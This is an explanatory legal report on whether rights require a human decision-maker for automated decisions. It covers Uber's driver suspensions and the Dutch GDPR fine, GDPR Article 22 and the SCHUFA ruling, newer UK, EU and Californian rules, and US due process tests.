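# Do Rights Require a Human Decision-Maker? Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Automated Decisions

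## Automated decisions, the human's possible roles, and the rights at issue

A decision about a particular person, or about something that person has said, is automated when software produces the outcome. Banks refuse loans this way, welfare agencies calculate or stop benefits, and social media companies take down posts. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the few steps usually involved. An organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score (such as the chance that a borrower will default), and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no person takes a meaningful part in it, and European law puts special restrictions on such decisions.

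Many legislatures now require a person to take part in automated decisions or review them. Whether human rights also require this is a separate and contested question. The answer depends largely on what the person is supposed to do and which right is at stake.

### Two cases

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software that suspended drivers' accounts when it found patterns in their trips that looked like fraud, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Suspended drivers could not earn anything through the app. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to a permanent ban. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. CNIL, the French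 authority that first received the complaints, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the ruling was based on the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

The other case concerns speech. A user repeats a hateful claim to mock the people who make it, and a platform removes the post as hate speech. The case is modeled on a Facebook comment from December 2020, a version of a well-known cartoon of a sweating figure choosing between two buttons. The user had put a Turkish flag over the figure's face. The buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Facebook removed the comment, but the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against the company's moderation, ordered it restored. In the decision, *"Two buttons" meme*, a majority read the comment as satire on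 a government that denies a genocide and justifies it at the same time. A minority thought the user's intent was too unclear to judge.

Human moderators removed the comment in that episode. Two of them looked at it within a short time of each other, and each found that it broke a different rule. From here on, this report assumes that a classifier (software trained to sort content into categories) removed it instead. This is realistic enough. In its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*, Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes classifiers trained on examples of hateful conduct that it runs alongside more advanced AI and human review.

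### Three roles for a person

A right to human involvement might require a *prior human decision*, in which a person decides before the outcome takes effect. It might require only *human review on request*, in which the software's outcome takes effect and a person reconsiders it if the affected person asks. Or it might require *human supervision of the system*, in which people monitor, correct and answer for the system as a whole without deciding each case.

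An invented example shows how much these roles differ. Suppose that fraud software flags 1,000 drivers in a month, that 100 of them are innocent, and, generously, that anyone who reviews a file decides correctly. Under a prior human decision, none of the 100 loses any income, but staff have to read 1,000 files while 900 fraudsters keep driving. Under human review on request, all 100 lose their income at first. If 40 appeal, staff restore their accounts. The other 60, who perhaps did not understand the notice or had already found other work, stay suspended. Under supervision of the system, nobody decides individual cases. Auditors take a sample, find that one flag in ten is wrong, and adjust the threshold, so that the software suspends perhaps 50 innocent drivers the next month instead of 100. This month's 100 do not benefit unless the company reopens their cases. But the adjustment helps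 future drivers who would never have appealed and so would get no help from review on request.

With the ironic post, the harms fall on different people. If a moderator must decide before the post is removed, it stays online in the meantime, which helps the satirist but harms the people under attack if the post turns out to be sincere. If the platform uses an upload filter, software that checks content before publication and can block it, nobody sees the post until a moderator reviews it. Review on request may restore the post only after the argument it belonged to has ended. A company can repay a driver's lost earnings, but it is hard to see what would compensate the satirist for the delay. People supervising the system might find that the classifier removes a lot of satire, but retraining it would help only future satirists.

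The phrase "human in the loop" is a problem because it covers all of these arrangements. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, explains it as inserting a human between the machine and the outcome of its work. Taken literally, that describes a human decision made before the outcome. Yet Clyde also applies the phrase to content moderators and to the GDPR's right to obtain human intervention, which people typically use once the outcome is known. Moderators sometimes decide before a post is removed, but only on the posts that reach them. Clyde points out that software has by then chosen which posts to flag as suspect and which of those to remove immediately. A platform could therefore truthfully say that it keeps humans in the loop even if no human reviewed most of its removals.

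The Uber dispute has the same ambiguity. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, as telling reporters that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". According to ABC News's *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber replied that the authority had examined policies the company dropped years ago, and that its approach includes "human reviews, robust safeguards" and a chance for drivers to appeal. By "first", Verdier means that a human should decide before a driver is suspended. An appeal provides human review only on request, so even an excellent appeals process would not meet that demand. Uber's statement does not specify whether its "human reviews" come before or after the suspension.

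The phrase "human in the loop" also covers human involvement of any quality, including an employee who approves every output after two seconds. Lawyers therefore speak of *meaningful human involvement*, which requires someone with the information, authority and time to reach a different outcome. The Oversight Board doubted that Facebook's moderators had the time and resources to assess satire, and recommended giving them access to local teams who would know the context.

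### The rights

Three texts contain most of the rights in question: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty of 1966; the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950; and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, proclaimed in 2000.

| Right | ICCPR | ECHR | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | Article 19 | Article 10 | Article 11 |
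| Right to be heard | in part, Article 14 | in part, Article 6 | Article 41(2)(a) |
| Fair trial | Article 14 | Article 6 | Article 47 |
| Effective remedy | Article 2(3) | Article 13 | Article 47 |

Freedom of expression covers both imparting and receiving information and ideas. States may restrict it only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Facebook defended its removal of the meme on these grounds, arguing that its policy was easily accessible, aimed to protect people from discrimination, and covered only a narrow set of generalisations. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) links this right to human review, treating the chance to appeal to a human as essential when software decides. It cites activists and journalists in the Middle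 East who said that Facebook's algorithms had mistaken their posts for the promotion of terrorism and removed their accounts.

The right to be heard is the right to put one's case to the decision-maker, and to have it considered, before or soon after an adverse decision. It comes mainly from administrative law. Under the EU Charter it binds the EU's own institutions, and the EU's Court of Justice also holds national authorities to it when they apply EU law. It would give the suspended driver a chance to explain that a faulty GPS signal made an honest trip look fraudulent. People can use this right properly only if they know what they are accused of. In the meme case, Facebook told the user that the comment had broken its rule on cruel and insensitive content. The user appealed against that accusation, but Facebook rejected the appeal under its hate speech rule without mentioning the change.

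A fair trial means a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. An effective remedy means that someone with the power to correct a violation will examine the complaint. Neither Uber's support staff nor Facebook's moderators are a tribunal, so for the driver and the satirist the right to a fair trial matters mostly if they go to court. It would matter much more if courts automated their judgments. In *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, Langford (2020) groups the objections to automated judgments into arbitrariness and discrimination, legal inaccuracy, hidden reasoning, and a wider gap between litigants who can predict or game the system and those who cannot. Langford takes these objections seriously but wants critics to weigh them against the bias and error of human judges. In Langford's view, a trial already depends on a whole system of actors, processes and rules,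 of which humans are one element.

None of these articles mentions software or states that the decision-maker must be human. The drafters very likely assumed that officials would be human. Readers of these texts disagree mainly about whether that assumption is part of the right or merely reflects how offices worked in 1950 and 1966.

All of these rights bind states first. A welfare agency that stops a benefit must respect them directly, but Uber and Facebook are not parties to any treaty. Legislation is the strongest way to reach companies because it can impose duties on them that serve the same interests, as the GDPR does. Courts can partly fill the gap by holding that a state fails in its own duty when it leaves people unprotected against private power. Companies can also make voluntary commitments. In 2021, Facebook undertook to respect rights in accordance with the Guiding Principles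 on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Oversight Board could therefore measure the company's decision against Articles 14 and 19 of the ICCPR. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations require only a response.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Governments began automating official decisions before there were laws about it. Langford notes that by 1972 Norway was calculating housing benefits through "fully automated legal decision-making", though a 1990 account of the scheme describes its automation as extensive but not total.

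France legislated six years later. Section 2 of its *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* barred courts from basing decisions that appraise human conduct on automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private organisations could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis, so a human had to be involved. Section 3 added a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind a result.

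Few countries copied it until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects that were based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the processing evaluated personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The driver's suspension fits that description well, but the post's removal fits it less easily because a classifier that scores a sentence does not necessarily evaluate the writer's character.

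In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) finds the reasons in the European Commission's drafts. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, which they would lose if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This second reason supports requiring human judgement, but it is also grounds for doubting that a person shown the computer's answer will exercise any.

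The Directive did not settle which role the human should play. Bygrave observes that a country could comply by letting people object to an automated decision, as Norway did, or by prohibiting such decisions outright, as Belgium did, in both cases with exceptions. Norway's choice resembles human review on request, and Belgium's resembles a prior human decision. The Commission had suggested a middle course for loans, in which a bank might approve applicants automatically but, if the score was negative, could defer its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The exceptions were also wide, allowing automated decisions connected with a contract or authorised by statute, provided there were safeguards such as a chance for the person to give their view. Bygrave compares the right to a house of cards, because it fell if any one of its conditions failed, but still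 considers the principle behind it indispensable. The right would probably affect private companies most, since administrative law in many countries already gave people broad rights of appeal against the state.

The *General Data Protection Regulation* of 27 April 2016 repealed the Directive and kept its rule as Article 22, the provision behind the Uber fine.

### The positions in dispute

Some writers argue that the right to be heard already requires a human decision-maker, because only a person can understand someone's defence and be accountable for the reply. Similarly, some argue that freedom of expression requires human judgement, because deciding whether a restriction on speech is necessary requires understanding what the speaker meant. Others find existing rights insufficient and propose a separate right to a human decision. Some would protect ambiguity, irony and fiction in their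 own right, so that people need not write in a way that software can classify. Opponents argue that people are entitled to the most accurate and fairest decision available, and that requiring a human can leave them worse off when software would decide better.

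## What current law requires of the human

The treaties may leave the question open, but Article 22 of the GDPR already binds companies and agencies in Europe. It gives human decision-makers two of the three roles described above. Its basic rule requires a human to decide first. Where an exception lets software decide alone, the affected person can usually ask for human review afterwards. Several newer laws elsewhere include only one of these two requirements.

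### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Rijo gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples of legal effects. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

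Losing access to the Uber app belongs with these, since it ends a driver's income from the platform at once. Removing the ironic comment probably does not, since its author loses only one remark in one thread. A cartoonist who lost a whole account, and the sales that came through it, would have a better claim. The rule in the 1995 Directive also applied only if the software evaluated personal aspects of someone. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which most naturally means that such evaluation is now an example rather than a condition, although the preamble still describes it as a condition.

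A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under October 2017 guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to draw up a shortlist. Consent must be free, and a driver who can either accept automated suspensions or stop working hardly gives it freely. If the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

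A company that relies on contract or consent must still offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. This list does not apply to decisions that a statute authorises. The statute must instead provide suitable safeguards, and only the preamble, which is not binding, lists human intervention as one of them. Arguably, then, a welfare agency could use software to stop benefits under a law that provides written objections and an appeal to a court, while a bank relying on a contract would owe its customer a human reviewer. This is odd, because human rights treaties bind the agency directly and do not bind the bank.

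Human review therefore has two legal functions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's councils, distinguishes review that determines whether a decision is solely automated from review that data protection law requires. If someone properly examines a driver's file before the suspension, Article 22 does not apply to the decision. Examining the file only after a complaint is a safeguard, and the suspension remains an automated decision that needed an exception.

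### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22, which gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions, protects those who don't complain. If it is a right that people must invoke, a company may automate these decisions until someone objects. If it is a prohibition, the company breaks the law with its first automated decision that no exception covers. In the earlier example, software suspended 100 innocent drivers and only 40 appealed. The other 60 have a grievance under Article 22 only if it is a prohibition.

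The wording favours the first reading. The provision is framed as a right, and it comes directly after the right to object in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights. The drafters used explicit language for the prohibition in Article 9, under which the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited".

The structure of Article 22 favours reading it as a prohibition rather than a right to object. Someone who has explicitly consented to a decision is not objecting to it, so a mere right to object would hardly need an exception for consent. It would also make little sense to guarantee human intervention in the exceptional cases if people had to ask for it in the ordinary cases too. In practice, people often do not know that software made the decision, so they may not know to object. The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in its December 2023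 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that Article 22 contains a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The draft no longer described a right and instead listed the same three exceptions as cases in which a significant decision may be solely automated. But it added that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would weaken the Working Party's narrow reading.

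AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban. That seems too strong for the new opening words, because the draft allowed solely automated decisions "only" under an exception. The description better fits the contract exception, which would have become much easier for lenders to use. Platforms could also have tried to rely on it for suspensions.

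National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, apparently supported the changes less. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early Council compromise appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that governments had agreed a negotiating position on the data protection amendments. Four days later the European Parliament still had no position, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Talks between the two could not yet begin, and Article 22 remained in its 2016 form.

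### When a score is already the decision

*SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) concerned a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender turned down an applicant who had a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions.

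The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, even though SCHUFA was the one that had it.

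Adding a human at the end may therefore not be enough to comply. Even if a loan officer signs every refusal, the score can still be the decision, depending on how much the officer relies on it. The Court set no threshold. An officer who departs from the score in 1 case out of 100 presumably draws strongly on it, and one who departs from it in 40 presumably does not, but the cases in between are unclear. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells fraud scores to ride-hailing platforms.

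SCHUFA would also struggle to use the contract exception, because its contracts are with lenders, not the people it scores. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national statute authorised the scoring.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. For example,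 the company could explain that the customer would have passed with two years at the same address instead of eight months.

Companies also cannot withhold the information simply by invoking trade secrets. They must submit the alleged secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court followed this guidance on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

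The Court connected explanation with human review. People need to know why software refused them before they can usefully give their point of view or contest the result. The human reviewer presumably needs to know too, because there is little to review if they can see a low score but cannot find out what lowered it.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced its €824,990,000 fine against Uber. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, a €1.2 billion penalty against Meta for transferring data to the United States.

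The case took six years. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL in 2020 on behalf of the French drivers and added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for data transfers.

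Besides the breach of Article 22, the authority found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the software suspended some drivers for supposedly taking detours to raise the fare and others for accepting trips they supposedly did not intend to complete. But a driver may take a detour because a road is closed, or leave a trip uncompleted because the passenger never appeared.

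Uber disputes the finding about permanent bans for low ratings. It told reporters that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. But *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's position as that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The wording may be only the reporter's paraphrase, and the appeal will have to settle the facts.

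Uber defended the temporary suspensions differently, saying that they were usually brief. Uber seems to be arguing that they did not meet Article 22's condition of significant effect, without denying that software imposed them. A court might accept that losing an hour's work is too minor for Article 22 to apply, but it would be surprising if it took the same view of a week's suspension for a driver who depends on the fares for a living.

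Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) calculates that the maximum would be about €1.78 billion, based on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and that the fine is 46% of that. The published decision does not divide the fine between the two violations, so it is hard to predict how much would remain if Uber wins on only one of them. According to the European Data Protection Board, the authority accepts that Uber has stopped the conduct.

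The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses the drivers' situation directly. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Unlike Article 22, this requirement has no exception for contracts or consent. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### When involvement counts as meaningful

The authority found no human in Uber's process, which made that part of the case simple. Most organisations will be able to point to someone who was involved and will argue that this was enough. Token involvement is not enough under the Working Party's guidelines, which the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record how much a human is involved and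 at what stage.

Dutch judges had already applied this kind of test to Uber. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a separate suit by drivers whom the company had removed for alleged fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had taken part in the decisions, but the court thought their contribution was little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated.

The most recent official attempt at a test for meaningful human involvement comes from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. After taking evidence for a year, the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to the summary in Crick (2026), *Human rights in the loop*, the committee wants a reviewer with enough information and independence to reach an objective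 view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would also require that the reviewer have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

Suppose an employee at a ride-hailing company sees a driver's name, a fraud score of 93% and two buttons, one to confirm the suspension and one to cancel it. The employee has formal authority to press either button but fails the Working Party's test, because the relevant data also includes the route, the traffic and whatever the driver has said about the trip, none of which the employee sees.

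Suppose a second employee has all of that, but needs a manager's signature for every cancellation and has a target of 60 files an hour. This employee has the information and may well be competent. But a minute per file is not much time to study a GPS trace, and the signature requirement makes it easier to confirm than to cancel. Crick's condition would exclude this arrangement, and the Working Party's probably would too.

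The committee's demand for independence goes further than either. An employee with full authority and plenty of time can study the whole file and still read every detour as suspicious because the screen displayed 93% first. Taken strictly, the demand might require reviewers to form a view before they see the score, which no European or British statute requires. The tests also set no minimum time per case or minimum rate of overrides (decisions to depart from the software's output), so regulators have to judge each arrangement by its details. Whether reviewers who pass the tests catch errors is a separate, empirical question.

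The committee's conclusions are also not law. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) called for clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions, a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator. The government's reply was due by 14 November. None had appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts complained to the prime minister about the delay.

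### Other models

Other legislatures have made quite different choices about when the person comes in.

| Law | Applies from | Human involvement required |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Human review on request; a prior human decision for most uses of sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses | Human supervision of the system |
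| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | A chance to opt out, or human review on request |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | A prior human decision on discipline and dismissal |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | 1 November 2021 | None unless the person refuses the automated decision |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | September 2020 | Review on request, not necessarily by a human |

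**United Kingdom.** The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British company can now let software take a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it, and let them contest the outcome. If Uber's software suspended a driver in Manchester today before any human had looked at the case, that alone would not make the suspension unlawful, but failing to provide these safeguards would.

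The British law is more protective than the GDPR in one respect, because its safeguards, including human intervention, also apply when a statute authorises the decision. A benefit claimant can therefore ask for human intervention, just as a bank customer can.

The Act also makes the quality of human involvement part of the legal test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful. These could clarify the test, but a government could also use them to approve fairly minimal review. Organisations will have to look to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, for detail. In April 2026 the minister Ian Murray told a parliamentary committee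 that the government was requiring the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will be non-binding guidance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026).

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not moderating social media posts. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the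 necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

None of this generally requires anyone to look at a particular case. One trained supervisor could oversee a system that rejects thousands of job applicants, if the supervisor could intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can waive this for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The Act also leaves the GDPR in place, so an employer could supervise its dismissal software as Article 14 of the Act requires and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR because no human decided to dismiss the worker.

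These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Unlike the data protection part of the Omnibus, this part has become law. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, lists it as in force from 27 July. Until the duties apply, the GDPR remains the main general EU law on human involvement in these decisions.

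California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making in 2025. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, health care and work, including the suspension of independent contractors. A business must notify people before it uses the software and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A driver working as an independent contractor may therefore have to accept an automated suspension first and appeal to a human afterwards, much as in the UK.

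The rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business stays outside them if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the Working Party's, but it is part of the regulation itself, whereas the European version is only guidance.

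**California's SB 947**, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, brings the human in earlier, before the employer acts on the output. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output with other information. The article *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), drawing on law firms' summaries, lists managers' evaluations, personnel records, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible sources. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

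This demand is more concrete than authority and competence, because the reviewer has to find something that supports the software's conclusion. SmarterArticles warns that the reviewer may check the machine "using the machine's own numbers". That concern seems justified where a personnel file consists mainly of productivity scores from the same system. It would be less of a problem with a witness interview. The requirement's effect will depend largely on which of the permitted sources employers choose, and they will probably choose the cheapest.

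Enforcement is fairly weak. Workers cannot sue under the act, and penalties run to $500 per violation. Workers learn of the software's role only after the employer has acted on its output. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and covered even innocuous tools.

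**China.** China's 2021 data protection law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse decisions made only by automated means. The right to refuse works only if the person invokes it, so it does not help someone who doesn't know that software made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a reading of Article 22 of the GDPR that would also have required the person to act.

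Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people request that a natural person review a solely automated decision. A presidential decree removed the words "natural person" in December 2018. In 2019 Congress tried to restore a human reviewer, at least in cases that the data protection authority would specify, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, saying it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit to consumers. Congress let the veto stand. Brazilians kept the right to a review, but a company could use a second program to conduct it.

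## The case that the right to be heard requires a human

Legislators can remove the protections in Article 22, as the UK has partly done. If the right to be heard itself requires a human, that requirement is harder to remove, because the right is in the EU Charter and, in a different form, in the US Constitution.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To be heard is to have one's reasons considered by someone who can change the outcome because of them.
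2. Software that only processes fixed inputs cannot consider reasons in this way.
3. So a human must make the decision, or at least review it.

Suppose the driver whose long detour looked like fraud took it because police had closed a bridge. The driver can type this explanation into a comments box, but the software scores only distance, time and fare. Nobody considers the explanation, and the outcome is the same as if the driver had typed nothing.

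The first premise seems right, and it is more demanding than it looks. It rules out a sympathetic call-centre worker who has no power to lift a suspension. It also rules out an employee who lifts one in ten suspensions at random, because nothing a driver says affects that employee's decisions.

The second premise is true of the software in the example, but it covers only software with fixed inputs. The conclusion follows only if no other kind of software could consider reasons either. Until a few years ago hardly anyone would have bothered to state that assumption, but the argument now largely depends on it. The conclusion also doesn't specify when a human must be involved, so either a prior human decision or human review on request would satisfy it.

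### What the legal texts guarantee

Article 41 of the EU Charter comes closest to the first premise because it pairs the right to be heard with a duty to give reasons. In *M.M.* (2012), an asylum case from Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice explained that authorities must pay "due attention" to what the person submits, examine the case carefully and impartially, and give detailed reasons for their decision. An agency whose software ignored the person's comments would fail this test. But the article does not specify that a human must examine the case.

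Article 47 of the Charter and Article 6 of the ECHR concern tribunals, and a benefits office is not a tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted that an agency's first decision need not meet Article 6, provided that the person can then take the dispute to a court with full power to reconsider it. A state could therefore automate the first decision and still comply, if people could challenge it in such a court.

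In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Like the treaties, they do not bind companies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients an oral hearing before stopping their payments. The justices thought written submissions unrealistic for people who often could not write effectively. They also wanted an impartial decision-maker who would rely on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result.

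### An automated benefit cut under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years later the Court made such hearings harder to obtain. George Eldridge received disability benefits. The agency sent a questionnaire, collected medical reports, told Eldridge that the disability seemed to have ended, and invited a written reply. Eldridge disputed the finding, and the agency stopped the payments anyway. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that this was enough, because Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if it went well. American courts still weigh the three factors that the justices set out:

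- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Suppose software cuts 1,000 people's benefits by $400 a month and is wrong about 50 of them. Anyone whose benefits are wrongly cut needs six months to win an appeal and goes without $2,400 in the meantime. The claimants' lawyers want a caseworker to read each file and the claimant's written reply before the cut takes effect. Each review takes an hour and costs $50, and the caseworkers catch 30 of the 50 mistakes.

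The first factor favours the claimants, especially if they need the money for food or rent, as the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* did. The Court thought Eldridge's position less desperate, because disability benefits do not depend on need. On the second factor, the reviews would prevent 30 people from wrongly losing a combined $72,000. On the third, the agency would spend $50,000 on staff. If the reviews also delayed every cut by a week, the agency would pay about $88,000 to the 950 people whose cuts were correct, and might recover only part of that.

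A court would consider more than the difference between $72,000 and $138,000, since a missing $400 can mean eviction for a claimant and hardly matters to the agency. The figures also favor the agency because they are based on the assumption that everyone wrongly cut will appeal. Still, the claimants could easily lose. If the software were wrong about 200 people and the caseworkers still caught three mistakes in five, the claimants would probably win, because the reviews would then prevent $288,000 of wrongful losses at a cost of about $124,000.

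The strength of a due process claim therefore depends heavily on the error rate, which can change over time. Langford repeats figures from Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who reported half a million flawed debt notices in Australia and 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario's benefits software. But Langford had difficulty finding evidence of the Ontario problem in later audits, and wonders whether the province had fixed it. If so, a due process claim that deserved to succeed in 2015 might have failed a few years later.

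The words "additional or substitute" are a bigger problem for the argument, because a safeguard need not be human. If a second program read the claimants' replies and caught 40 mistakes at a dollar a file, a court applying *Mathews* would have good reason to prefer it to the caseworkers. Under the three factors, a hearing is valuable mainly because it prevents mistakes. Anyone who thinks people deserve a hearing even when it doesn't change the outcome needs another justification, such as dignity.

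### What courts have required of administrators

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a system from the software company SAS that rated them by their pupils' progress on tests. The district could end the contracts of teachers with low scores. People at the district made those decisions, but neither they nor the teachers could recalculate a score, because SAS kept its method secret. A federal judge in Texas let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, finding that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The judge thought that if the teachers won, the remedy would be to stop the district from using secret scores for such decisions, while SAS could keep its method secret. The case then settled. Involving more people in the decisions would have helped these teachers little, because they needed a score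 that someone could check, and the judge thought due process might require one.

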